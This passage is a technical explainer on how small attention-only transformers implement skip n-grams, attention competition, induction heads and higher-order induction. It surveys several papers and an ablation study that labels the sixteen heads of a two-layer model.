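compared with 0.965 when there were two other tokens. The head now adds 1.5 to the logit of "mind" instead of 2.9, which makes "mind" less than 5 times as likely relative to other tokens, where before it was 18 times. With 1,000 other tokens the weight drops to 0.05 and the head hardly matters. "Keep" would need a score of 7.3 to get back to 0.965 among 52 others, and another 2.3 for every tenfold increase in their number.

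A model can avoid much of this dilution if its texts begin with a special start token. Suppose the start token has a score of 4, "keep" has 8 and each ordinary token has −4. "Keep" then receives 98% of the attention in a text with 52 ordinary tokens and 97.6% in one with 1,000. When "keep" is absent, the start token receives 98% in the shorter text and 75% in the longer one. If the start token's OV entries are close to zero, the head has little effect until one of its patterns matches.

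Competition between specific tokens is harder to remove. In the example with scores of 4 and 0, suppose we replace one of the 52 other tokens with a token that has a score of 7 and no OV entries. The weight on "keep" falls from 0.51 to 0.05, and the head adds only 0.14 to "mind". The entries QK[in, keep] and OV[keep, mind] are unchanged, but the new token has nearly eliminated their effect. A skip-trigram can't represent this because it includes only one earlier token, here "keep", along with the current token and the next one.

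In a one-layer model, the new token can only lower all the other attention weights by the same factor. It can't change their relative sizes, because each token's score depends only on that token, the destination and their positions.

### A task that skip-trigrams can't solve

Not every one-layer attention-only model is mathematically equivalent to a set of bigrams and skip-trigrams, though some readers took the 2021 description to mean that. A very small task with four possible texts shows this. The model has to predict the token after Q.

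| Text | Next token |
|---|---|
| A C Q | T |
| A D Q | F |
| B C Q | F |
| B D Q | T |

Each earlier token on its own leaves T and F equally likely. The answer depends on how the earlier tokens combine, a pattern known as exclusive or (XOR).

With skip-trigrams, each earlier token contributes a fixed amount to the logit of T minus the logit of F. Call these amounts a, b, c and d, and let q be the contribution of the current token. The two texts that end in T require

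a + c + q > 0 and b + d + q > 0,

so a + b + c + d + 2q must be positive. The two that end in F require

a + d + q < 0 and b + c + q < 0,

so the same sum must be negative. No set of numbers can satisfy both conditions. Recording the exact position of each source wouldn't help either, because each of these tokens only ever occurs in one position.

Two attention heads can solve this task by making tokens compete for attention. From Q, head 0 gives B a score of 8, C and D scores of 4, and everything else 0. If B is present, it takes 98% of the attention, and because B's OV entries are zero, head 0 contributes almost nothing. If A is present instead, C or D gets 96.5% of the attention, and head 0 promotes T for C and F for D. Head 1 gives the score of 8 to A instead of B, so it is active only in texts with B, where it promotes F for C and T for D. With OV entries of 3, the correct token ends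 up about 2.8 logits ahead in all four texts, which gives it a probability of about 94% when only T and F are compared.

A skip n-gram with four tokens, such as "A … C … Q → T", would also solve this task. But a one-layer model can handle longer combinations in the same way, because softmax makes each attention weight depend on the scores of all the tokens. The general claim is that for any fixed n, a one-layer model with enough heads and a large enough vocabulary can compute something that no sum of skip n-grams can.

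### What the counterexample settles

The counterexample disproves exact equivalence. It doesn't show how often trained language models use competition in this way, because someone chose its weights by hand. The person who proposed it thought ordinary training would find the solution easily, and offered a more realistic hypothetical case in which a head attends to nouns in news articles and promotes related nouns. In a Python file, the same head attends strongly to the programming keywords and writes nothing. A list of its skip-trigrams would include all the noun patterns but wouldn't show that they are inactive in code.

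A co-author of the 2021 framework replied that this is competition between skip-trigrams, and compared it to proteins that bind to one another. A protein that binds more strongly can block a weaker one, but it still makes sense to talk about how strongly each protein binds. In this view, "skip-trigram" is a name for a pair of entries, one in the QK table and one in the OV table, and was not meant to imply that the patterns act independently within a head. The co-author also conceded not having realized that competition could produce behaviour like that in the XOR task. A footnote in the original paper does mention the underlying fact that softmax involves every possible source token.

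The two sides therefore agree about the mathematics and disagree only about the paper's claim that all the parameters are "contextualized and understandable". The QK and OV tables, together with the position terms and the direct path, determine the simplified model's output for any text. But understanding what an entry does in practice also requires knowing which other high-scoring tokens tend to appear in the same text, which has to be learned from the data.

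Whether a skip-trigram is a "bug" also depends on the data. The weights store "keep … in → bay" in the same way as "keep … in → mind", and we need to know English to tell which is a mistake. But studying the data alone isn't enough, because an explanation that fits one kind of text can fail on another. The framework's author gave this as a reason to keep working from the weights, and recalled that an early analysis of arithmetic in language models had failed when it was applied to ordinary text instead of arithmetic expressions.

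The same exchange produced several guesses about what one-layer models do besides apply plain skip-trigrams:

- *Decay with distance.* A head can lower a source's score the further back it is. This seems likely for "keep … in → mind", since a "keep" from three paragraphs ago is poor evidence.
- *Hierarchies.* One pattern can block another, as in the XOR task.
- *Counting.* If "keep" has a score of 10 and the start token 0, one "keep" already takes all the attention and a second adds nothing. If "keep" has 0 and the start token 5, each has a weight of less than 1%, and two have nearly twice the effect of one.
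- *Recognizing the type of text.* Tokens such as "yield" and "return" can attract attention from any destination and promote whatever is common in Python.

These behaviours differ in how much they threaten the skip-trigram description. Decay with distance only requires table entries that vary with the length of the gap, as in some of the older count-based models. A sum of fixed contributions can't produce hierarchies or saturating counts. All of these were conjectures about what a head could do, though rules about counting and absence did later turn up in GPT-2 small. In the same exchange, the person who proposed the counterexample reported, without figures, one investigation in which a trained model was "somewhat but not excellently described" by bigrams and skip-trigrams. A commenter went further and said that results from Anthropic and from Lauren Greenspan clearly demonstrated that sets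 of skip-trigrams are a poor model of even very small trained transformers.

### Naming the indirect object with two heads

A trained model provides a less artificial test, though still a small one. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained one-layer models on a simplified version of an English task. In "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Each simplified text contains a start token, two different names, a repeat of one of them and a marker, after which the model must predict the name that wasn't repeated. Six names give 6 × 5 × 2 = 60 texts. The models had no MLP layers or layer normalization, and their residual stream had only 8 dimensions.

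With one head, the model gave each of the two names in the text a probability of about 50%. With two heads it reached 100% accuracy, which shows that the model can represent the solution. Every training batch contained all 60 texts, so the experiment didn't test whether the solution would carry over to new names.

Adhikari compared the two heads' outputs with the sum and the difference of the two name directions. Head 0 attends about equally to the first two names and promotes both, so its output is close to "correct plus incorrect". Head 1 puts about half of its attention on the repeated name, and its output is closest to "correct minus incorrect", though it also contains some of the sum. When the model adds the outputs, the incorrect name largely cancels and the correct one receives a contribution from both heads.

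Skip-trigrams fail at this task only if they ignore position. Adhikari takes it as known that skip-grams can't perform it, and presents the result as further evidence that one-layer transformers can do more. But a fixed rule can add 1 to the logit of each name in the first two positions and subtract 1 from the logit of the name in the third. The repeated name then gets 1 − 1 = 0, the other name gets 1, and names that don't appear get 0, so the rule is always right. This rule is a plain sum of skip-trigrams with fixed gaps and needs no competition. The two trained heads look rather like it, with head 0 adding both names and head 1 mostly subtracting the repeated one.

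Without position information, a sum of fixed contributions does fail. To rank the repeated name below the other one, each occurrence of a name has to lower that name's logit relative to the rest, but then a name that isn't in the text gets the highest logit. Adhikari also trained the two-head model without position information, and it reached only about 70% accuracy, so the transformer didn't fully solve the task in the setting where simple skip-trigrams can't.

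According to Adhikari, head 1 always attends to the repeated name and to the earlier occurrence of the other name, so the name in the third position would change how the head divides its attention between the first two. In one layer that is impossible for any particular pair of names, because the third name can lower the weights on the first two but can't change the ratio between them. Changing the ratio would take a second layer. The pattern probably comes from averaging over many pairs.

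### Giving the model three-way terms

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025), in *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*, propose changing attention itself. In their third-order "HyperAttention", a destination gives a score to each pair of source tokens instead of to each single token. Softmax turns these scores into weights over all the pairs, and each pair has its own effect on the output. In the notation used above, the head's contribution for a pair of sources a and a′ becomes

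f₁(a, a′, b) × f₂(a, a′, c).

Ustaomeroglu and Qu apply this to the skip-trigram bug with the phrase "keep the deadline in". When the current token is "in", the pair "keep" and "deadline" can strongly promote "mind", without the head having to promote it whenever "keep" appears. This argument is theoretical. They did not test it on such phrases, and it relies on an extra word to make the meaning clear. Their definition allows a more direct solution, because the current token can itself be one of the pair. "Keep" with "in" can therefore have one list of outputs and "keep" with "at" another, which would let the head promote "mind" and "bay" separately even in "keep it in" and "keep it at".

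They did test the general design on web text, using models with one layer, one head and a 256-token window. These models also had MLP layers.

| Type of attention | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.28 |
| Product of several scores for the same two tokens | 60.22 |
| Third-order HyperAttention | 51.26 |
| Third-order, with separate weights for the two sources | 48.50 |

Third-order attention lowered perplexity by 18% with the same number of parameters, or by 22% in the version with separate weights, which has slightly more. The variant in the second row, which makes the scores more elaborate without bringing in a third token, lowered perplexity by only about 3%. Third-order attention also takes more computation. A window of 256 tokens contains 32,896 pairs, counting each token paired with itself, so the work grows with the cube of the text's length instead of its square. Ustaomeroglu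 and Qu describe an approximation that would avoid most of this extra work, but they did not use it in these tests.

In an ordinary transformer, the MLP layer after attention can combine information about the source and the destination without an extra attention head. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) studies this in a one-layer model trained on simple children's stories, with a bilinear MLP, which multiplies pairs of inputs. For each output token, the weights give a table of how strongly each source interacts with each destination. When the output was an opening quotation mark, 99 of the 100 largest entries for one head paired a verb of speech, such as "say", "shout" or "whisper", with a comma or colon. Because every output has its own table, the scores for "mind" and "bay" could depend on the destination in different ways without a second head. The result covers only the largest entries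 for one kind of output, and the paper doesn't test whether the model has fewer bugs.

### What the bugs cost

Nobody seems to have measured how much these unwanted patterns add to the loss. Elhage and colleagues raised the question in 2021 and left it open. They also left open how far the bugs persist in larger models, where they expected other components to hide some of them. The perplexity gains from HyperAttention don't measure the effect of the bugs, because attention to pairs can help with any prediction that depends on two earlier tokens, whether or not a bug was involved.

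Anthropic's later study of interference weights came closer to a direct measurement, since it measured what happens when individual entries are removed. But the bug isn't in any single entry. OV[keep, bay] is useful after "at" and harmful after "in", so the effect of removing it would combine the lost benefit with the avoided harm. A direct measurement would have to leave the tables unchanged, cancel the head's contribution only for triples such as "keep … in → bay", and record how the loss changes on ordinary text. Researchers would first have to decide which triples are bugs, which is probably the hardest part with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

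## How does following a skip n-gram differ from induction?

A head that follows a skip n-gram relies on a pattern it learned in training, whereas induction completes a pattern that may occur for the first time in the current text. A model predicts "States" after "the United" because that contiguous n-gram was common in its training text. It predicts "mind" after "keep it in" because the skip n-gram "keep … in → mind" was also common there, with many different words in the gap. In a story that begins "Mr Quill met Ana. Mr", "Quill" is a good guess for the next word even if the training text never contained "Mr Quill". To make that guess, the model has to use the earlier "Mr Quill" in the story.

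Induction has the general form [A][B] … [A] → [B], where A and B can be any tokens. A model could in principle memorize this as a collection of four-token skip n-grams, one for each pair of A and B. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would need 2.5 billion of them. An induction head replaces them all with one rule, which is to find the current token earlier in the text and copy whatever came after it.

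### The induction circuit

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in their two-layer attention-only models. The circuit uses one head from each layer. The circuit works as follows in "Mr Quill met Ana. Mr", with each word and the full stop as one token.

The first-layer head is a previous-token head, which attends from each position to the position just before it. It copies information about the token there and adds it to the residual stream. Each position then holds its own token and a record of the one before:

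| Position | Token | Record of the previous token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | start token | none |
| 1 | Mr | start token |
| 2 | Quill | Mr |
| 3 | met | Quill |
| 4 | Ana | met |
| 5 | . | Ana |
| 6 | Mr | . |

The second-layer head is the induction head. At position 6 it computes a query from the current token, "Mr", and compares it with keys computed from the records. Only position 2, which holds "Quill", has a record of "Mr", so it scores high. If a match scores 8, the start token 4 and everything else 0, "Quill" receives 98% of the attention. The head's OV table copies, so attending to "Quill" raises the logit of "Quill". If the OV entry for "Quill" is 4, the logit rises by about 3.9.

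If "Mr" had not occurred before, no record would match and the start token would get 90% of the attention. Elhage and colleagues observed that induction heads in their models attend to the start token and do nothing when the current token has not occurred before.

The induction head depends on K-composition, which means that its keys contain something an earlier head wrote. In a one-layer model, the score between a destination b and a source a comes from the table entry QK[b, a], apart from any effect of position. In the second layer, the previous-token head adds a term that depends on a⁻, the token before the source:

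score = QK[b, a] + Match[b, a⁻].

The Match table is the product of the induction head's query and key matrices and the previous-token head's value and output matrices, with the embedding matrix at both ends. For induction, the entries with b = a⁻ should be large.

Elhage and colleagues checked this in one of their two-layer models. They measured how strongly each second-layer head reads from each first-layer head by multiplying the relevant matrices and comparing the size of the product with the sizes of its factors. Only K-composition with a single first-layer head stood out. (A software bug caused an error in the published diagram of these values, which the team later corrected.) They then applied their eigenvalue test for copying to the matching and OV tables, and the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both. The team had picked out these heads for their large K-composition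 and asked whether that made the result circular. The signs are still evidence, because a large matching table could just as easily have had negative eigenvalues.

In the trained circuit, the first-layer head attends mainly to the previous token, but also somewhat to the current token and the one two positions back. Some other two-layer models develop a head that attends a little further back, presumably so that an induction head can match more than one token. Models that put position information into the residual stream can also build induction heads in a different way, by finding the earlier occurrence of the current token and then moving one position forward.

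*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each and no MLP layers are enough for basic induction. In its construction, the first layer uses only positions and the second only compares tokens.

### When copying looks like induction

A one-layer model can produce the same prediction in many texts without this circuit. Suppose it has learned the copying skip-trigram "Quill … Mr → Quill", because "Quill" is sometimes a surname. In the story above, the model attends from the final "Mr" to "Quill" and promotes "Quill", just as an induction head would.

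A small change to the text separates the two:

"Ana Quill met Mr Dodd. Mr"

An induction head attends to "Dodd", the word that followed "Mr" earlier. If the copying head has also learned "Dodd … Mr → Dodd", it attends to both surnames and promotes both, because its scores don't depend on what came before each name. Its QK table records which tokens can plausibly follow "Mr" in general, but not which one followed it in this text.

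In ordinary writing the two methods often make the same prediction, since a surname that has already appeared in a story and is about to follow "Mr" has probably followed "Mr" before. The methods are even more alike on words split into tokens, such as "R" and "alph", though a one-layer head can continue only words whose pieces it learned in training. Elhage and colleagues showed an induction head working on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where the tokenizer splits names such as "Dursley" into several tokens. Once a name has occurred, an induction head can supply its later pieces without having learned the name.

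Models may learn to use skip n-grams, the simpler method, before they learn induction. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes an experiment on transformers trained on a task that requires learning from examples in the text. The experiment removed the first-layer heads' direct effect on the output but kept what the second layer received from them. In the fully trained model, this lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%. Earlier in training, the same heads did help reduce the loss, perhaps through skip-trigrams, but the test doesn't show which patterns they used.

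### Repeated random tokens

Repeating a sequence of random tokens several times makes it much easier to tell induction from memorized patterns. Neighbouring tokens in the sequence are unrelated, so n-grams and skip n-grams learned in training don't help predict the next token, and the repetition is the only regularity.

If a model processes two copies of a block of 50 different tokens, chosen at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, its best possible loss on the first copy is the logarithm of 50,000, or about 10.8 per token. From the second token of the second copy onward, an induction head can predict each token by finding where the previous token occurred earlier and copying the token that followed it, which could bring the loss close to zero.

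A model without induction could still get its loss below 10.8 by favouring tokens that have already appeared. If it spread its probability evenly over the 50 tokens in the block, its loss would be 3.9. A falling loss therefore doesn't prove induction, and the test should also check that the model prefers the right token to the other 49. The length of the block should vary too, because with a fixed length of 50, a head that always copied the token from 49 positions back would also pass.

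Elhage and colleagues ran their two-layer model on a random sequence repeated three times. The induction heads attended to the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current token, as the theory predicts. The evidence is a diagram of attention weights multiplied by the lengths of the value vectors, which keeps the start token from dominating when a head attends to it without moving any information. The diagram shows where the heads attend but gives no accuracy figure.

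The table compares the three behaviours. Its last two rows describe the usual case, and the number of layers needs some qualification.

| | Contiguous n-gram | Skip n-gram | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | United → States | keep … in → mind | [A][B] … [A] → [B] |
| What the weights store | particular tokens in fixed positions | particular tokens with a gap of any length | a rule for matching and copying |
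| Where the head looks | a fixed number of tokens back | at the source token, wherever it is | at the token after an earlier copy of the current one |
| Attention layers | none for a bigram, one for longer n-grams | one | two |
| Repeated random tokens | no help | little help, from copying at most | correct token from the second copy on |

### How much can one layer do?

One layer of attention is enough to represent a contiguous n-gram model, under some generous assumptions. *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* (Svete and Cotterell, 2024) proves that for every n-gram model, there is a transformer that gives every text exactly the same probability as the n-gram model does. The simplest construction uses one layer with n − 1 heads. For a 4-gram model, three heads each pick out one of the last three tokens, such as "The", "quick" and "brown". The transformer then combines these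 into a single marker for that exact sequence and looks up the probabilities of the next token.

The combining step, which the attention-only models of the previous section lack, lets the model give "The quick brown" a prediction unrelated to those for its parts. But the construction's final vector has one entry for every possible history, so a trigram model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need a vector of 2.5 billion numbers, compared with 768 in GPT-2 small. A more compact version may exist, though Svete and Cotterell suggest that it might need to store each number much more precisely.

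The proof also assumes either hard attention, in which all the weight goes to the highest-scoring position, or a sparse alternative to softmax that can give positions a weight of exactly zero. It doesn't cover softmax itself, which always gives every position some weight, but Svete and Cotterell conjecture that softmax can approximate the same models when texts have a finite average length.

A transformer with one head per layer can also represent an n-gram model by using n − 1 layers, each passing information one position further along. A single head in a single layer is enough if the processing after attention is more complicated. Svete and Cotterell conclude that looking at individual heads is not a reliable way to tell whether a transformer has learned an n-gram model. Consistent with this, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but not heads that attend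 two tokens back. They suggested that pairs of previous-token heads in successive layers might retrieve information from two tokens back instead.

Induction is harder for one layer. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, define the task exactly. At each position, the model must output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a special symbol if there was none. They measure a transformer's size by the product of three numbers:

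h (heads) × m (numbers in each vector) × p (bits per number).

For a one-layer model to solve the task on texts of n tokens, this product must grow at least in proportion to n. With two layers, it needs to grow only with the logarithm of n, if the vocabulary has at most n tokens. Doubling the length of the text then adds only a fixed amount to the required product.

The proof turns the transformer into a means of communication. Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob wants to know one of them. Alice doesn't know which, and she can send only one message. She therefore has to send at least k bits. If her list is 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob wants the third bit, they can write the sequence

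0 **1** 0 **0** ? **1** 0 **1** ?

in which Alice's bits are in bold. Bob supplies the other symbols and puts a question mark just before the bit he wants. At the final question mark, induction finds the earlier one and outputs the 1 that followed it, which is Bob's answer.

In a one-layer transformer, each head's output at the last position is a weighted average over all the tokens. Alice can work out her tokens' share of that average without knowing Bob's tokens, because each key and value depends only on one token and its position. She sends Bob her share for every head, which takes a number of bits proportional to h × m × p, and he adds his own tokens' share and runs the rest of the model. If the model solves the task, Bob learns his bit, so the message must contain at least k bits, which sets a lower limit on the model's size. This argument fails with two layers, because a previous-token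 head in the first layer mixes Bob's symbols into the positions of Alice's bits.

The result covers any token embeddings, any way of representing position and any processing after attention, so adding an MLP layer at the end wouldn't help. But it rules out less for models of practical size than the paper's title suggests. For a one-layer model with 12 heads, vectors of 768 numbers and 16 bits per number, the product of these is 147,456, so the proof doesn't rule out induction on texts shorter than about 295,000 tokens. (The proof uses only three symbols, so a bound that accounted for a large vocabulary might be stricter.) Something else must explain why one-layer models of ordinary size fail to develop induction heads. Sanford and colleagues note that Bietti and co-workers had difficulty training one-layer models on an induction task, while two-layer models could learn it.

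A similar limit applies to nested brackets. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a one-layer transformer whose size doesn't grow with the length of the text can't recognize Dyck languages, which consist of properly matched bracket sequences. A skip n-gram such as "( … → )" can make a closing bracket more likely, but it doesn't track which brackets are still open.

### Matching more than one token

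Matching only the current token is often ambiguous. In "the red fox saw a red hen near the red", the last word appears twice earlier, so an ordinary induction head would divide its attention between "fox" and "hen". A head that matched the last two tokens would attend to "fox", since only "fox" came after "the red".

Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov data*, call this a higher-order induction head. A head of order k gives its highest attention to the positions where the k preceding tokens match the last k tokens of the text. If several positions match, the head can average over the tokens at those positions. This gives the same ratio of counts as an ordinary n-gram model, but counted in the current text instead of the training text.

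The usual test data are Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the last k symbols. Each sequence has its own randomly chosen probabilities, so a model can't memorize which symbols tend to follow which and has to count them as it reads.

Rajaraman and colleagues found that such heads need a smaller model than previous work had suggested. They trained models with two layers and one head per layer that learned chains of order 4, and models with three layers that learned chains of order 8, the highest tested. They also proved that three layers with one head each are enough for any order. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) reduces this to two layers.

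| Type of transformer | Layers | Heads in first layer | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-only | 2 | k | Rajaraman and colleagues |
| Attention-only | grows with the logarithm of k | 1 | Rajaraman and colleagues |
| With MLPs and layer normalization | 3 | 1 | Rajaraman and colleagues |
| With MLPs and layer normalization | 2 | 1 | *What One Cannot, Two Can* |

The constructions in the last two rows compress the k tokens into a weighted average, with weights proportional to powers of three so that order matters. For k = 2, the nearer token gets a quarter of the weight and the farther one gets three quarters. The average of the two preceding tokens is ¼ "red" + ¾ "the" at "fox" and ¼ "red" + ¾ "a" at "hen". The text ends in "the red", which also gives ¼ "red" + ¾ "the". The last attention layer compares these averages using cosine similarity, which is 1 for "fox" and 0.1 for "hen". The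 same two words in the wrong order would give 0.6. Multiplying the similarities by a large constant before softmax puts nearly all the attention on exact matches.

This comparison needs two averages at each position, one over the preceding tokens and one that includes the current token. An earlier step in the 2025 proof uses a second head to compute the second average. The final version instead uses the MLP between the layers, which computes it from the first average by removing the oldest token and adding the current one.

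Like the n-gram constructions, this one shows what a model can represent under some demanding conditions. The vectors need 6S + 3 numbers for a vocabulary of S tokens, or 301,545 for GPT-2's vocabulary. The required precision grows with k and with the logarithm of the text's length. The paper's proof that training finds the solution covers only k = 1, in a simplified model where most parts are already set correctly. Experiments give some support for higher orders. In a two-layer model trained on chains of order 3, the first head attended to the three preceding tokens, with more weight on those further back, as in the construction.

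In *In-Context Language Learning*, Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for higher-order matching in a task closer to language. They generated small random "languages", each defined by a set of states and rules for moving between them and producing symbols. A model was given several strings from a language it hadn't seen in training and had to predict further strings. Transformers did much better than recurrent and convolutional networks. They contained heads that matched several preceding tokens, and smoothed n-gram models using counts from the input strings closely approximated the transformers' predictions.

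Akyürek and colleagues call these "n-gram heads", a name that could also describe heads that memorize n-grams from training. The heads in their study store a way to match sequences, but take the sequences themselves from the input text. The team also built such heads into models of ordinary language, which lowered perplexity by up to 6.7% in models with 340 million parameters. So matching longer contexts is useful for real text, though this result doesn't show how often ordinary language models learn to do it by themselves.

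### When the gap comes from the text

In some patterns, the model can learn from training which tokens go together but has to infer the length of the gap from the current text. *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) introduces a task of this kind. All its sequences share one table of probabilities for which symbol follows which, but they differ in the lag, the distance at which the table applies. With a lag of 3, for example, each symbol depends on the one three places back, and the two in between are irrelevant. The lag is the same throughout a sequence, but it isn't given to the model.

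The shared table resembles a set of skip n-grams, since the model can store it in its weights. Finding the lag is more like induction, because the evidence is in the text. A general higher-order induction head could solve the task without the table, by counting what follows each combination of symbols. But with five symbols and lags of up to 3, it needs on the order of 5⁴ = 625 examples, and the sequences have only 128 symbols.

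D'Angelo and colleagues describe a solution with three layers of attention and no MLPs. For possible lags of 1, 2 and 3, it works like this:

1. At each position, a first-layer head asks how well each possible lag explains the current symbol. If the symbols one, two and three places back would produce it with probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1, they receive 12.5%, 75% and 12.5% of the attention. The attention scores are the logarithms of the probabilities, so softmax turns them back into the right proportions.
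2. The second layer collects these percentages from the whole sequence. A single position proves little, because an unlikely symbol can occur by chance. Each of three heads takes every third position, which keeps the figures for different lags from getting mixed up.
3. The third layer compares the averages and attends to the symbol at the lag with the highest one. The output weights contain the shared table, which gives the probabilities for the next symbol.

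D'Angelo and colleagues call the third-layer head a selective induction head. It chooses what to copy by adding up evidence about the lag, whereas an ordinary induction head does so by matching a token.

They then trained standard three-layer transformers from scratch on sequences with five symbols. The trained models predicted as well as a method that picks the lag under which the whole sequence is most probable. Their first and third layers had almost the same attention patterns as the hand-built solution. The second layer differed somewhat, probably because there are many ways to collect the same information. Two-layer models failed with either one or three heads per layer, and adding layers beyond three made no difference.

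Extra heads in the second layer helped until there was one for each possible lag. When both had only one such head, trained models still did better than the hand-built version, and D'Angelo and colleagues couldn't explain how. The method works only if the correct lag gets the highest average in the long run. They proved this for two lags and a few other special cases, but relied on simulations for the general case.

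The task covers only part of what a skip n-gram head must handle. A head that follows "keep … in → mind" finds "keep" by its identity, so it doesn't have to infer the distance. A selective induction head would be more useful in text with a regular layout, such as a table in which each entry depends on the one directly above. The number of columns would set the lag, which the model could infer from the first few rows. D'Angelo and colleagues didn't test this on real text.

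## Which heads in a small trained transformer follow skip n-grams?

In a small two-layer model with 16 heads, the clearest skip n-gram head is 1:4, which helps predict the last word of phrases such as "prevent … from" and "keep … safe". Heads 1:3 and 1:5 mostly handle bracket patterns, which are also skip n-grams. Skip n-grams make up over a third of the predictions that depend most on head 1:1, though ordinary n-grams make up a larger share.

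These findings come from Wang and colleagues, who switched off one head at a time and looked at which predictions got worse. Elhage and colleagues started from the weights instead, looking for large entries.

### From ablation to a label

The model has eight heads per layer, no MLP layers and about 3 million parameters. Its context window is 1,024 tokens, and its vocabulary is 5,000 tokens, cut down from GPT-2's 50,000. It was trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, books, papers and code. Training ran for 50,000 steps of 100 texts each, or about 5 billion tokens if every text was 1,024 tokens long.

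The procedure for each head has five steps:

1. Mean-ablate the head.
2. Take 100,000 samples of training text and measure how much the ablation raises the loss on each token.
3. Keep the 1,000 positions where the loss rises most, along with the head's attention weights there.
4. Test each position for induction, then for a bracket pattern, then for a skip n-gram, then for an n-gram, and stop at the first match.
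5. Label the head according to the pattern that matches the most positions.

The four tests differ in how strict they are. The induction test requires the next token to complete a repetition from earlier in the text and the head to attend most to the correct token. The bracket test requires the next token to contain a closing element that matches an earlier opening one, with correct nesting in between, but the head may attend anywhere. The skip n-gram test typically compares the most attended token, the current token and the next token with a list of patterns that the team wrote. The n-gram test uses all the text from the most attended token to the next token, and is met if the same sequence appears at two or more of the collected positions. It has no limit on sequence length and no minimum for the attention.

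Suppose ablating a head makes "from" much less likely after "prevent the dam", and the head attends most to "prevent". If the phrase hasn't occurred earlier in the text, the position fails the induction test. It also fails the bracket test, but "prevent … from" is on the list, so the position counts as a skip n-gram. If the pair weren't on the list, the position would count as an n-gram only if the exact words "prevent the dam from" appeared at another collected position. Otherwise it would stay unmatched.

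### The sixteen heads

Wang and colleagues identified the previous-token and induction heads using standard scores for those behaviours. They also separated out a current-token head, which attends almost entirely to the current token, and called all the others multigram heads. The percentages below are the main shares of each head's 1,000 positions, and most come from the labels on a bar chart in the study.

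| Head | Type | Main matches | Typical predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:0 | multigram | n-grams 76.5% | set phrases with prepositions, such as "plenty of room" |
| 0:1 | previous-token | induction 85.8% | proper nouns |
| 0:2 | multigram | n-grams 79.4% | words after a closing parenthesis |
| 0:3 | multigram | n-grams 82.5% | various n-grams |
| 0:4 | previous-token | induction 58.7% | dates, multiple spaces |
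| 0:5 | current-token | n-grams 42.9%, induction 25.9% | several n-grams; role unclear |
| 0:6 | multigram | n-grams 62.3% | words after a closing quotation mark |
| 0:7 | multigram (bracket) | brackets 23.4% | brackets, including nested ones |
| 1:0 | multigram | n-grams 83.7% | numbers, prices, "year-ago" |
| 1:1 | multigram | n-grams 50.2%, skip n-grams 37.5% | proper nouns, "more … than" |
| 1:2 | multigram | n-grams 84.9% | dates, starts of sentences |
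| 1:3 | multigram (bracket) | brackets 43.2%, skip n-grams 32.6% | "neither … nor", abbreviations |
| 1:4 | multigram | skip n-grams 43.6%, n-grams 22.6% | "prevent … from", news phrases |
| 1:5 | multigram (bracket) | brackets 98.0% | parentheses, quotation marks |
| 1:6 | induction | induction 48.1% | repeated punctuation and symbols |
| 1:7 | induction | induction 48.1% | repeated words in ordinary prose |

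A head can have a high percentage even if it stores few patterns. Among the six multigram heads in layer 1, head 1:0 has the most distinct patterns and head 1:5 has the fewest, since a handful of bracket types can account for nearly all of 1:5's positions.

The skip n-gram percentages exclude bracket patterns, which have their own category. Head 1:4 has the highest percentage without them, but if we include them, head 1:3 rises to 75.8% and overtakes it.

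### Why a bracket is a skip n-gram

Wang and colleagues define brackets broadly to include ordinary brackets of every shape, quotation marks, and the symbols that mark bold or italic text in Markdown. They also include split constructions such as "both … and", "either … or", "most … ever" and "why … ?". All of these fit the definition of a skip n-gram because the opening element makes a particular closing element more likely across a gap of any length.

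Patterns like "neither … nor" don't quite have the form of a skip-trigram. The destination in "keep … in → mind" is always "in", but the word before "nor" can be almost anything, so "neither … nor" fixes only two tokens. A head could store it with a high QK score for "neither" from many different destinations and a large OV entry from "neither" to "nor".

In the sentence "The offer was neither fair nor legal", head 1:3 should attend mostly to "neither" when the current token is "fair", because Wang and colleagues found that the bracket heads in layer 1 attend mainly to the matching opening element. The head's output then makes "nor" more likely.

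Head 1:5 does the same for punctuation. In

He walked home (the "last" train had gone)

it should attend mainly to the opening parenthesis when the current token is "gone". The opening quotation mark is closer, but its partner has already appeared. Since a plain skip n-gram doesn't track which brackets are still open, 1:5 may need help from layer 0.

Ablating head 1:5 also sharply raised the loss on closing parentheses in artificial sentences the team wrote. This is a fairer test than the 1,000 positions, because the sentences weren't selected for being sensitive to 1:5.

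The case for 0:7 is weaker. It affects similar predictions, but its attention is more spread out, and the tests matched only 23.4% of its positions to brackets and left 61% unmatched. Wang and colleagues checked the unmatched positions by hand and found that many were brackets. Their program used the characters next to a quotation mark to judge whether it was opening or closing, and this rule was sometimes too strict. Other positions were similar to brackets, such as text in capitals with several spaces on either side. Most of the rest seemed to be skip n-grams.

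### Verbs, quotations and split words

The skip n-grams that head 1:4 follows come mainly from phrasal verbs and other set phrases. They include "prevent … from", "keep … safe", "let … go", "accused … of", "asked … whether" and "turn … into". Some pair a verb with a likely object, as in "solve … problems" and "violated … laws".

Phrasal verbs are split constructions too, but Wang and colleagues keep them apart from brackets because the second part is often optional, as "from" is after "prevent an accident". After "prevent", the model therefore has to predict whether "from" will come at all, as well as when, while after "(" it only has to predict when the closing bracket will come. The pairings also depend more on individual words. A model has to learn separately that "accused" goes with "of" and "prevent" with "from", but one general rule covers parentheses.

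The line between the two groups isn't sharp. The study counts "more … than" as a bracket pattern, although "She wants more time" is complete without "than".

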